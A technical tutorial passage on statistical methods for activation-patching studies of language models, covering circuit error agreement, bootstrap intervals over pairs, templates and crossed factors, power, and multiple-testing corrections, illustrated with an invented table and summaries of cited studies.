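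To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct case that had a similar gap (within 0.1) between its two highest candidate logits. On the name task, they found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. Under mean ablation, agreement on correct cases fell to between 81.9% and 94.9%, while agreement on errors remained between 11.1% and 42.4%. In each of the four circuits, agreement was still at least 39.5 percentage points higher on correct cases than on errors.

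Matching made much more difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For Llama-3.1 8B and a circuit with 2% of the connections, matching reduced agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, while agreement on errors was 54.9%. The test set contained only 122 errors, so the 8-point difference in favour of the errors could easily be due to chance. The original gap of about 25 points seems to have come mainly from differences in margin. But for Gemma-2 2B on ARC-Easy, an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at three circuit sizes.

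Matching correct and wrong answers on the size of their margins controls for random disturbances, which would reverse both equally often, but a general push towards the right answer can still leave a large gap between their reversal rates. In the invented table, pairs 7 and 8 would match exactly because their clean logit differences are 0.5 and -0.5. If a circuit added 0.6 to every logit difference, pair 7 would stay correct and pair 8 would change from wrong to right.

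Such a push probably contributes to the gap for Edge Pruning, whose circuits favoured the right name more strongly on average than the full model did. It is a less convincing explanation for the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which favoured the right name slightly less strongly on average than the model did.

### The docstring counterexample

Error agreement need not be low. In the docstring task, a small four-layer transformer has to continue a Python function's documentation with the name of the next argument. The model chose a wrong name from 14 candidates in 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts.

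Under mean ablation, a 500-connection circuit found with EAP-IG matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. After margin matching, this gap grew to 12.6 points. But the result depends on the replacement values. When the researchers replaced the missing activations with constants trained to reproduce the full model's output, the same circuit matched 89.9% of correct answers and 60.0% of errors.

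A small gap can also mean that a circuit's agreement on correct answers has fallen. For the hand-built docstring circuit, using activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on correct answers dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%. Agreement on errors rose only from 35.8% to 38.9%. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without both percentages.

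### Filtering versus circuit extraction

It would be tempting to blame the missing errors on correct-case filtering, but the automated methods used no such filter. They extracted their circuits from data that included errors:

| Task and model | Prompts used for extraction | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | 13,000 | 135 (1.0%) |
| Docstring, four-layer transformer | 3,000 | 1,027 (34.2%) |
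| ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 2B | 1,119 | 430 (38.4%) |

On the name task, the errors may have been too rare to influence the search. Rare errors can't explain the result for Gemma on ARC-Challenge, where a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors.

Giving errors more influence on extraction helped only partly. In a separate experiment on the name task, Zhang and colleagues raised the errors' share of the total weight to 50%. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct cases fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. When they instead used 500 errors and 500 correct cases, agreement was 44.2% on errors and 91.4% on correct cases.

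These experiments show that circuit extraction can miss a model's errors even when the data contain many of them. They also show that a test on correct cases alone can't detect that a circuit fails to reproduce those errors. They don't show how filtering affects extraction, which would require extracting one circuit from all cases and another from correct cases only, then testing both on the same prompts.

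The mix of prompts affects which circuit is extracted, even without a filter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits from different variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people. A circuit from one variant was faithful on the other in fewer than half of the pairs. Filtering to correct cases could also change the extracted circuit if it removed most examples of one variant.

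### Patching the errors directly

Neither Saynova and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how filtering out errors changes the average effect of a single patch. An experimenter can measure this by applying the same patch to cases the model answers correctly and cases it answers incorrectly, then comparing the average effects.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that tell a model not to say a particular word, deliberately includes both failures and successes in its patching sample. The sample has 250 prompts in five groups of 50, split evenly between the two outcomes where enough of each were available. This provides enough cases of rare outcomes for comparison, but a plain average over such a sample does not describe the original population. In the invented table, giving equal weight to the pairs that pass the two-sided filter and those that fail it would give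 a mean effect of 0.12 instead of 0.19. Weighting each group by its share of the population corrects this.

Another design tests whether a patch can repair an error. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) takes activations from a case that a vision-language model answers correctly and inserts them into one that it gets wrong. The patch succeeds if the model then gives the right answer to the second case. The two cases must have different right answers so that the patch can't succeed by copying the first case's answer.

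That rule works less well if there are only two possible answers. Any patch that changes a wrong answer then produces the right one, so it will appear to repair the error even if it only damages the computation. Patching in activations from unrelated prompts would show how often this happens.

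## How to bootstrap over pairs

The ten invented pairs have a mean patching effect of 0.19, but another ten would have given a different mean. The bootstrap estimates how much the mean varies from sample to sample, using only these ten pairs.

### The algorithm

A bootstrap over pairs treats each pair as a unit and keeps the results of its clean, corrupted and patched runs together. For a sample of $n$ pairs, the steps are:

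1. Draw $n$ pairs at random from the sample, with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recompute the whole statistic from the drawn pairs.
3. Repeat this $B$ times and store the $B$ results.
4. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% percentile interval.

One draw from the invented table might contain pairs 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 10. It omits pairs 2, 5 and 9, and its mean effect is 0.20. Resampling reuses the stored logit differences instead of running the model again, so thousands of repetitions take seconds.

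For a plain mean, a formula gives the same standard error without any simulation. With $E_i$ for the patching effect of pair $i$ and $\bar E$ for the mean,

$$SE_{\text{boot}} = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (E_i - \bar E)^2.$$

The ten effects have $\hat\sigma = 0.239$, so their mean has a standard error of 0.075. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.34, and the percentile interval is almost the same, 0.05 to 0.34. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, Evan Miller (2024) considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a mean over many questions. He reserves it for complicated statistics or sampling schemes, and patching studies often have both.

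### What the resampling assumes

Ideally, we would measure sampling variation by drawing many fresh samples from the population of pairs and computing the mean of each. The bootstrap draws from the sample instead, on the assumption that the sample resembles the population. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes this as an instance of the plug-in principle, which means substituting an estimate for whatever is unknown. The usual formula for a standard error also follows this principle by using the sample's standard deviation in place of the population's. The bootstrap substitutes the sample's entire distribution for the population's.

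The results therefore centre on 0.19, the sample's own mean, not the population mean $\theta$. Resampling can't improve the estimate or correct a bias in the way the pairs were built. If the templates over-represent sentences in which the head matters most, every resample will tend to do the same, and the interval won't widen to account for it.

The bootstrap also assumes that the sampled units are independent draws. Pairs that share a template or a name can badly violate this assumption, and the bootstrap's output does not show when they do.

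### Why small samples give narrow intervals

A standard interval for the mean of a small sample uses Student's t distribution. For the ten effects it runs from 0.01 to 0.37, so the bootstrap interval of 0.04 to 0.34 is 18% shorter. Part of the difference comes from dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ in the formula for $\hat\sigma^2$, which makes the standard error 5% too small. The rest comes from multiplying the standard error by 1.96 instead of 2.26. The t interval uses the larger multiplier because ten observations give only a rough estimate of the spread.

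Hesterberg calculates that, with ten observations from a normally distributed population, an interval with both faults misses the true mean 4.8% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%. A nominal 95% interval therefore covers the mean only about 90% of the time. With 80 observations, the miss rate on each side falls to 2.8%. He notes that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, which is backwards for the percentile interval.

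Increasing $B$ reduces resampling noise, but it moves the lower end of the percentile interval toward 0.05, not toward the t interval's 0.01. In a full count of the ten billion ordered ways to draw ten pairs from ten, the mean is 0.04 or lower in 2.3% of them, so the exact lower end is 0.05. Because 2.3% is so close to 2.5%, a run with 1,000 resamples would report 0.04 about four times in ten, and a run with 10,000 about one time in eight.

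There is still a case for a large $B$. Hesterberg reports that Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 1,000 resamples were enough for an interval. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, because resampling now takes little time and two people who analyse the same data shouldn't get noticeably different answers.

One simple way to correct the standard error is to draw $n-1$ units instead of $n$. Drawing nine pairs per resample from the table raises the standard error from 0.075 to 0.080, which matches the classical formula.

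### Percentile, bias-corrected and studentised intervals

The percentile interval suits patching because its endpoints convert along with the statistic when a researcher changes scale. For example, an interval of 0.05 to 0.34 for the mean effect in logit difference corresponds to multiplying the odds by 1.05 to 1.40, and the result is the same whether the researcher computes the percentile interval before or after converting.

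Symmetric intervals can lead to different conclusions for a ratio and its logarithm. Hesterberg compares the risk of heart disease at high and low blood pressure, where the estimated ratio is about 2.1. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, the value for equal risk. The same calculation on the logarithm gives an interval that excludes equal risk. The percentile interval for the ratio is 1.31 to 3.70 whichever scale the analyst starts from.

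*Expanded percentile intervals* correct for small samples by using more extreme percentiles. For ten observations, they use the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th.

*Bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) intervals also change which percentiles to use. They shift both percentiles if the fraction of bootstrap results at or below the observed statistic differs from half, and they adjust for skewness. They don't correct for small samples. For the invented head, they would move each end of the percentile interval by at most 0.02.

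*Studentised intervals*, also called bootstrap-t intervals, replace the t distribution with one estimated from the data. Each resample gives its own mean $\bar E^*$ and standard error $SE^*$, and from these

$$t^* = \frac{\bar E^* - \bar E}{SE^*}.$$

If $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ are percentiles of the $t^*$ values and $SE$ is the standard error in the original sample, the interval is

$$\big(\bar E - q_{0.975}\,SE,\;\; \bar E - q_{0.025}\,SE\big).$$

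The upper percentile sets the lower end of the interval. This method needs a standard error for every resample, which is easy to compute for a mean. A statistic with no standard error formula requires a second bootstrap inside each resample.

| Method, for the ten effects | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 1.96 bootstrap standard errors | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Percentile | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Expanded percentile | 0.02 | 0.37 |
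| t interval | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| t interval with a formula correction for skewness | 0.02 | 0.38 |

The last row is a cheap approximation to a studentised interval. All five intervals exclude zero, but the t interval does so only narrowly.

Skewness matters more in larger samples, where the other errors have shrunk. Patching effects can be strongly skewed when a head has a large effect on a few sentences and almost none on the rest. Hesterberg tested how many observations from a skewed (exponential) population each method needed for its error rate on each side to be within 10% of the intended 2.5%. The studentised interval needed about 100, the percentile interval about 2,400 and the t interval about 4,800. The percentile interval is asymmetric in the right direction, but only about a third as much as it should be.

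With a few hundred pairs and mildly skewed effects, the choice of interval method rarely changes a conclusion. With fewer than about 30 pairs, a t interval or an expanded percentile interval is safer than the plain percentile interval. A studentised interval is worth the extra work when a few pairs account for most of the average effect.

### Pairs or templates

The general rule in Hesterberg's guide is to resample the way the data were drawn. The ten invented pairs come from five templates with two pairs each, and one could repeat the study in at least three ways.

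| What a repetition would draw | What to resample | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new pairs from each of the same five templates | Pairs within each template | 0.016 | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| Ten new pairs from a random mix of the same templates | All ten pairs | 0.075 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| Five new templates, with two pairs each | Whole templates | 0.104 | -0.01 to 0.39 |

The mean is 0.19 in every row. Only the last row's interval allows for kinds of sentences the study didn't include, and it contains zero. A claim about how the head behaves in English sentences of this general type needs that interval, however many names the researcher tried in each template.

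The interval in the first row is also too narrow for its own purpose. With only two pairs in each template, dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1/2}$. The correct standard error is 0.022. Hesterberg met this problem when he taught staff of a British government department who wanted to bootstrap a survey with two people in each stratum.

Templates matter so much here because the two effects within a template are nearly equal. Economists and other social scientists often handle such data with a clustered standard error, which Evan Miller recommends for language model tests. It adds the products of deviations within each group to the ordinary squared standard error:

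$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{\substack{i,j \in c \\ i \neq j}} (E_i - \bar E)(E_j - \bar E)$$

Here $c$ runs over the templates. If the results for pairs within a template are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the second term is near zero. If the results are always the same, each template counts as one observation. For the invented table, the formula gives 0.107, close to the cluster bootstrap's 0.104.

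The size of the correction is hard to guess without computing it. When Miller applied the formula to real test results, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

### Why five templates are too few

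Like any bootstrap, the cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small, and here the sample size is the number of templates. By Hesterberg's calculation, a rough interval from five independent units misses the true value 7.7% of the time on each side, so its coverage is about 85%. The calculation assumes a normal distribution, and five template means are too few to check that assumption.

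With only five templates, we can list every resample. The 3,125 ordered draws give a percentile interval of -0.01 to 0.39. A studentised interval does not help here, because in 35 of these resamples all five drawn templates have the same mean effect, which makes the standard error zero and $t^*$ undefined. A t interval calculated from the five template means runs from -0.13 to 0.51, which better reflects the uncertainty from having only five templates.

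If the researcher used more names to make 1,000 pairs from the same five templates, the standard error from resampling pairs would fall to about 0.008, but the standard error for new templates would stay near 0.1. Writing more templates would reduce the second error, even if each template had fewer pairs.

### Several results from one prompt

A study can also create groups without templates. If each prompt in a pair serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, the pair yields two effects, and a resample should include both or neither.

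Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, obtained four results for each prompt. They gave two open-weight reasoning models a description of an ethical dilemma, with and without the user's suggestion that its author was in the wrong. They generated one response under each version, then compared the model's next-token probabilities for both responses under both versions, in both directions.

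Im and colleagues patched activations at the question and at filler tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, to test where the suggestion acts. Patching both sets closed 16.2% of the gap between the two versions' output distributions in one model and 19.3% in the other. They computed 95% intervals by resampling the source prompts 1,000 times, which keeps all the results from one dilemma together. If the four results for each dilemma were identical, a bootstrap that treated them as separate observations would give a standard error half the correct size.

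### Names crossed with templates

Templates and names are crossed factors, meaning that a name such as "Mary" can appear in many templates and each template uses many names. Two pairs may therefore share a template, a name, both or neither. Resampling templates keeps pairs with the same template together but doesn't account for the similarity between pairs with the same name.

The same structure arises when many people respond to the same small set of test items, and the researcher wants to generalise to new people and new items. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) recommends resampling each factor separately in that case. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses this method in detail. Applied to patching, it would work as follows:

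1. Draw templates with replacement, as many as the study has.
2. Separately, draw names with replacement.
3. Keep every pair whose template and name both came up, and count it once for each combination. A pair counts six times if its template came up twice and its name three times.
4. Recompute the statistic, and repeat.

Owen models each observation as the sum of an overall mean, a row effect, a column effect and a remainder, with variances $\sigma_A^2$, $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. If rows are templates and columns are names, let $\nu_A$ be the average number of pairs that share a given pair's template, counting the pair itself, and $\nu_B$ the same for its name. For $N$ pairs, the variance of the mean and its two bootstrap estimates are approximately

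$$\text{true: } \frac{\nu_A\sigma_A^2 + \nu_B\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2}{N} \qquad \text{naive: } \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2}{N}$$

$$\text{pigeonhole: } \text{true} + 2 \times \text{naive}$$

The naive bootstrap, which resamples individual pairs, omits the factors $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$. Suppose a study crosses 50 templates with 100 names to make 5,000 pairs, and all three sources of variation have a standard deviation of 0.2. The true standard error is 0.035. The naive bootstrap gives 0.005, and resampling templates alone gives 0.028 because it ignores the variation between names. The pigeonhole bootstrap gives 0.035.

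The pigeonhole formula slightly overestimates the variance. As Owen explains, Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data. An interval that is a little too wide is still better than the far too narrow one that a naive bootstrap can give. In a set of Netflix film ratings, the average rating shared its film with about 56,000 others, so a naive bootstrap would understate the films' contribution to the variance by roughly that factor.

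Prompts for indirect object identification have more than two crossed factors, since each template takes two names, a place and an object. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) covers such cases by drawing the levels of each factor independently. The factor with the fewest levels usually deserves attention first. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates to produce 100,000 examples, so each template supplied thousands.

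### Comparing two components

Researchers often want to know whether one head matters more than another. Checking whether the intervals around each head's mean effect overlap ignores that both effects were measured on the same pairs.

Suppose a second invented head has effects of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0, -0.1, -0.1, -0.1 and -0.2 on pairs 1 to 10. Its mean is 0.09, with a rough interval of -0.05 to 0.23. This overlaps heavily with the first head's interval of 0.04 to 0.34, but the first head has the larger effect in nine of the ten pairs and an equal effect in the other. The mean difference within pairs is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.014, which gives an interval of 0.07 to 0.13.

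The variance of a difference explains the contrast:

$$\text{Var}(\bar E_1 - \bar E_2) = \text{Var}(\bar E_1) + \text{Var}(\bar E_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\bar E_1, \bar E_2)$$

Both heads have large effects in template A and small ones in template E, so their means rise and fall together across bootstrap samples, and the covariance term removes most of the variance of their difference. Resampling the two heads independently would drop that term and give an interval of -0.10 to 0.30. The effects of real heads are seldom this strongly correlated, but even a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable heads halves the variance compared with independent resampling. If one head compensates for another, the correlation can be negative, which makes the paired interval wider than the independent one.

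If the intervals for two heads don't overlap, we can conclude that their effects differ, because the standard error of the difference is at most the sum of the two separate standard errors. The effects may also differ when the intervals overlap, so overlap doesn't settle the question. This reasoning applies to heads the researcher chose in advance, since picking the largest of many effects requires a further correction.

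Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, use joint resampling to compare two changes to a prompt. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The relevant quantity is the difference between the two rates, since the first alone could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

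Yang and colleagues resample cases, each consisting of an original prompt, its gender-swapped version and its reworded version. For each resample, they draw cases once, compute the rates for both conditions from that draw, and take the difference. They point out that drawing separately for each condition would inflate the variance. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these differences, using 1,000 resamples in most experiments and 10,000 for the exam questions. They found the two rates statistically indistinguishable.

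They also report a one-sided p-value, the share of resampled differences that are zero or negative. This p-value can be below 5% even when the two-sided 95% interval includes zero, so readers need to know which one was used to call a result significant.

Patching experiments could use the same design. An experimenter could patch a head from a minimal pair and, separately, from a reworded version of the same prompt with the same answer. Bootstrapping the difference between the two effects, while keeping each prompt's two patches together, would show how much of the minimal-pair effect exceeds the disturbance that any replacement causes.

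Software can do some of the bookkeeping. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for language model tests that takes a table with one row per item and handles paired comparisons and clusters. A table of patching effects has much the same layout. The paper stresses that the library's methods are decades old.

### Ratios

For a ratio of means, each resample must recompute the numerator and the denominator from the same pairs. In the invented table, the mean patching effect divided by the mean total effect is 0.066. The ratio's standard error is about a fifth of its value, compared with two-fifths for the mean patching effect alone. A resample with many copies of pairs 1 and 2 raises both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio moves less than either. Dividing the ends of the interval for the mean patching effect by the mean total effect, 2.87, treats the denominator as fixed and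 would make the interval wider than necessary.

The mean of the ten separate ratios is much less stable. It is -0.015 with a standard error of 0.054, and its bootstrap interval mostly reflects how often pair 10 is drawn. The mean ratio averages 0.04 in the about 35% of resamples that omit pair 10, and -0.09 in the 26% that include it at least twice.

When the mean total effect is close to zero, even the ratio of means is unreliable whichever interval is used, so it is better to report the patching effect in logits.

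### Success rates near 0% and 100%

Some studies count successes, such as patched runs in which the model gives the clean answer. If a patch succeeds in all 20 cases tested, every resample also contains 20 successes, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The usual standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is also zero. The patch could still fail in other cases, despite the zero-width interval and zero standard error.

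An exact interval asks which true success rates are compatible with the count. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the rate at which 20 successes in a row would happen just 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{20} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83$$

The interval is therefore 0.83 to 1. Raising the lower end to 0.95 would take 72 successes without a failure. With a single failure, the bootstrap interval is still too short, though it looks reasonable again. For 19 successes in 20, the percentile interval is 0.85 to 1, while the exact interval starts at 0.75.

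The same arithmetic works when the observed rate is zero. Salazar and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model's answers followed the image in none of 200 pairs. If each pair counts once, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval is 1.8%.

Exact intervals assume independent cases, so they don't account for cases that share a template. If the 20 successes came from five templates and cases from the same template always succeeded or failed together, the evidence would amount to five successes in five, and the lower end of the interval would be 0.48.

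Measures of agreement can also fail at the boundary, when all or nearly all of a model's answers are the same. On one medical task in Yang and colleagues' study, a model gave the same answer in 99 of 100 cases. About 37% of resamples would omit the odd case, leaving a correlation between two sets of answers undefined. In the researchers' simulations of that task, two measures calculated from counts of yes and no answers never detected an effect, however large, while measures that used the model's output probabilities kept their full sensitivity.

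### Where the filter enters

After filtering to correct cases, a researcher can resample in two ways. The first is to discard the failed pairs and resample the rest. The seven invented pairs that pass the two-sided filter have a mean effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.076, which gives a rough interval of 0.15 to 0.45. This interval is for the mean effect in the population of pairs that the model answers correctly, and it treats the number of passing pairs as fixed.

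The other way is to resample all ten candidates and apply the filter inside each resample. The number of kept pairs then varies, as it would if the study were repeated. This doesn't require rerunning the model, because a pair that passed once will pass every time. But if the filter depends on the whole sample, as when a researcher drops the 10% of pairs with the smallest total effects, each resample needs its own cut-off.

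Filtering inside each resample barely changes the standard error for the mean of the kept pairs, which rises from 0.076 to about 0.077. It matters for intervals on quantities that describe the filter itself, which can't be computed without the failed pairs. The share of pairs kept is 70%, with a percentile interval of 40% to 100%. The filter raises the mean by 0.11, from 0.19 to 0.30, with a rough interval of 0.00 to 0.22 for the increase.

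The choice should depend on how the researcher collected the pairs. Filtering inside the bootstrap suits a study that started with a fixed list of candidates. If the researcher instead generated prompts until enough of them passed, the number kept was not random, so it is better to resample the kept pairs.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately fixed the numbers of correct and wrong cases, and their bootstrap keeps those numbers fixed by drawing from the two groups separately in each of 10,000 resamples. Wang and colleagues' circuit matched GPT-2 small 84.3 percentage points more often on correct answers than on errors, with an interval of 82.0 to 86.6. Drawing within groups narrows the interval when each template has only two pairs, but not here, because the smaller group has hundreds of cases. The bootstrap also holds each circuit fixed, so the intervals don't include the variation that a new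 search for the circuit would add.

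## Small effects and searches over many components

An interval over pairs shows whether a mean effect differs from zero. To show that the effect is larger than an arbitrary change in the same place would cause, a researcher has to make such changes and measure their effects. To judge whether it is large enough to matter, the researcher has to choose and justify a threshold. The mean effect of 0.19 in the invented table could pass any one of these tests and fail another.

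### How many pairs a small effect needs

For independent pairs whose effects have standard deviation $\sigma$, a 95% interval with half-width $h$ needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2$$

pairs. The ten invented effects have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a half-width of 0.05 takes 97 pairs.

That isn't enough to detect a true mean of 0.05 reliably. With 97 pairs, the estimate would fall below 0.05 about half the time, and the interval would then include zero. The chance of detecting an effect that exists is called power. For 80% power, the calculation adds 0.84, the 80th percentile of the normal distribution:

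$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

For a true mean $\mu$ of 0.05, this gives about 196 pairs. An effect half as large would need four times as many.

With ten pairs, the standard error is 0.08 and the power to detect a true mean of 0.05 is about 10%. The estimate would have to reach about 0.16, three times the true value, for its confidence interval to exclude zero. Small studies therefore miss most small effects and overestimate the ones they detect.

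These numbers depend on the guess at $\sigma$. If the effects are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.25 from ten pairs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.17 to 0.46, so a half-width of 0.05 could require anywhere from about 45 to 325 pairs. The sample size in the formulas is also the number of independent units, which for a claim about new templates means templates, not pairs. The five template means in the table have a standard deviation of 0.26, so an interval of the same width would require about 105 templates, regardless of how many names the researcher tried in each.

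### Searching all 144 heads

Researchers often patch every attention head in turn and report the ones with the largest effects. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so if every true effect were zero, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag 0.05 × 144 = 7.2 heads on average.

If all 144 heads had a true effect of zero, and their estimates were independent with a standard error of 0.08, the largest estimate would average about 0.21 and would exceed the invented head's 0.19 in about 72% of searches. A mean of 0.19 on ten pairs is therefore moderate evidence of an effect for a head the researcher chose in advance, but almost no evidence for a head chosen because it had the largest estimate in a search.

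The estimates aren't independent, because all the heads are patched on the same pairs. Positive correlation between the estimates lowers the average of the largest one but leaves the expected number of false positives at 7.2. The false positives tend to cluster, with many in some samples and none in others.

Selection also inflates estimates of real effects. If all 144 heads had a true effect of 0.05, the largest estimate would average 0.26, and a paper that reported it without correction would overstate that head's effect fivefold.

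### Correcting for the search

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 144 heads, 0.05/144 is 0.00035, or 0.00017 in each tail of a two-sided test. An estimate then has to be 3.58 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With a standard error of 0.08, that threshold is 0.29. With only ten pairs, the appropriate t multiplier is about 5.6, which raises the threshold to nearly 0.45. In a larger study the added burden is moderate, since detecting a mean of 0.05 with 80% power takes about 490 pairs instead of 196.

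A percentile bootstrap with 2,000 resamples can't produce such an interval. On average, only 0.35 of the 2,000 results would lie beyond each end, so the ends would depend on the one or two most extreme resamples. Getting an average of ten results beyond each end would take nearly 58,000 resamples. Multiplying the standard error by 3.58 avoids the need for so many, but it relies on the normal approximation far out in the tails, where it is least accurate.

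Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive. A researcher who wants a list of heads for further study may accept a few, as long as they are a small share of the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls that share, called the false discovery rate. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ heads, where $q$ is the permitted rate. Suppose five heads have p-values of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0009, 0.0012 and 0.0016, and the other 139 are all above 0.05. Bonferroni accepts two heads. With $q$ = 0.05, the fifth threshold is 0.0017, so Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all five.

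The guarantee is for the average over repeated studies. It holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but heads that compensate for each other can have negatively correlated effects. A version valid under any correlation divides $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 5.5 for 144 heads. In the example, this version would accept none of the five.

Simultaneous intervals use the correlation between heads instead of guarding against the worst case. In each resample, the researcher draws one set of pairs, applies it to every head and records the largest standardised deviation:

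$$M^* = \max_j \frac{|\bar E^*_j - \bar E_j|}{SE_j}$$

Here $\bar E_j$ is the mean effect of head $j$. If $c$ is the 95th percentile of the $M^*$ values, the intervals $\bar E_j \pm c\,SE_j$ should contain the true means of all 144 heads at once in about 95% of studies, so they remain valid for whichever head turns out to have the largest effect. The multiplier $c$ would be about 3.57 if the heads were independent and 1.96 if their estimates always moved together. With 2,000 resamples, 100 values lie beyond $c$, which is plenty for estimating it. Like other bootstrap methods, this one is less reliable with few pairs.

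A simpler approach is to choose a head using half of the pairs and measure its effect on the other half. The noise that affected the choice doesn't affect the second measurement, so an ordinary interval from the second half is valid. With 200 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.25, this interval extends 0.049 on each side of the estimate, while a simultaneous interval from all 200 pairs could extend as much as 0.063. However, the head chosen from 100 pairs may be the wrong one, and the result covers only that head.

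The two halves also have to be independent in the way the claim requires. If we choose the head using the odd-numbered pairs in the invented table and measure its effect on the even-numbered pairs, every template appears in both halves. The second half then tests only whether the effect holds for new pairs from the same five templates.

### Two standard deviations from the average head

Zhang and Nanda used a two-standard-deviation rule to detect heads. The rule resembles a significance test, but its standard deviation measures how much heads differ from one another, not how uncertain each head's mean is, so a head can pass whether its mean comes from ten pairs or ten thousand.

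If every true effect were zero and the noise were normally distributed, six or seven of the 144 heads would still lie more than two standard deviations from zero. Adding pairs wouldn't lower that number, because the threshold would shrink along with the noise.

The rule can also miss effects that are certainly real. Suppose one head has an effect of 3.0, three heads have 0.3 and the other 140 have exactly zero, all measured without error. The large effect raises the standard deviation to 0.25 and the threshold to 0.53, so the rule misses the three heads at 0.3. For any set of effects, at most a quarter of the heads can lie two or more standard deviations from the mean.

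The heads that Zhang and Nanda detected using logit difference are probably not noise, because they belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already found by other means. But their detection rule measures whether a head stands out from other heads, so a paper that uses it should also report an interval over pairs.

### Perturbations of the same size

Any patch disturbs the model's internal state, and part of the change in output may come from the disturbance itself rather than from the information in the clean activation. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention layers with Mamba layers.

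They replaced each block's output with its average over a set of reference images and recorded how far accuracy fell. They then added the perturbation this caused, but with its channels (the entries of the vector) shuffled. The shuffled perturbation has the same size and is added at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed. They call the difference between the two drops in accuracy the content effect.

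In the smallest model, removing one block reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points over 50,000 images. The content effect, which compares the real ablation with shuffled perturbations, averaged -0.016 points across the model's 12 blocks (90% interval -0.044 to 0.016), so shuffled perturbations reduced accuracy about as much as the real ones. After correction for multiple tests, the real ablation was significantly worse than the shuffled one in only one block.

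The test can detect content effects where they exist. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only classifier, seven of 12 layers had a significant content effect, but in two of those the shuffled version did more damage than the real ablation. In the first layer, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia point out that shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small, which is disruptive in some networks. As a check, they also flipped the signs of randomly chosen channels, which preserves each channel's magnitude, and got much the same results for MambaVision.

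Measuring an effect with a single shuffle can be misleading. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks had content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one shuffle, but the effects averaged over ten shuffles were 0.00 to 0.09 points.

This experiment removed blocks from a vision model, so its numbers don't transfer to patching heads in a language model, but its design can be reused. In denoising, the perturbation is the clean activation minus the corrupted one. An experimenter could shuffle the entries of that difference, add the result to the corrupted activation, and repeat with several shuffles. The average effect of these shuffled patches would estimate how much of the real patching effect comes from damage to the corrupted run alone, and the experimenter could subtract it within each pair.

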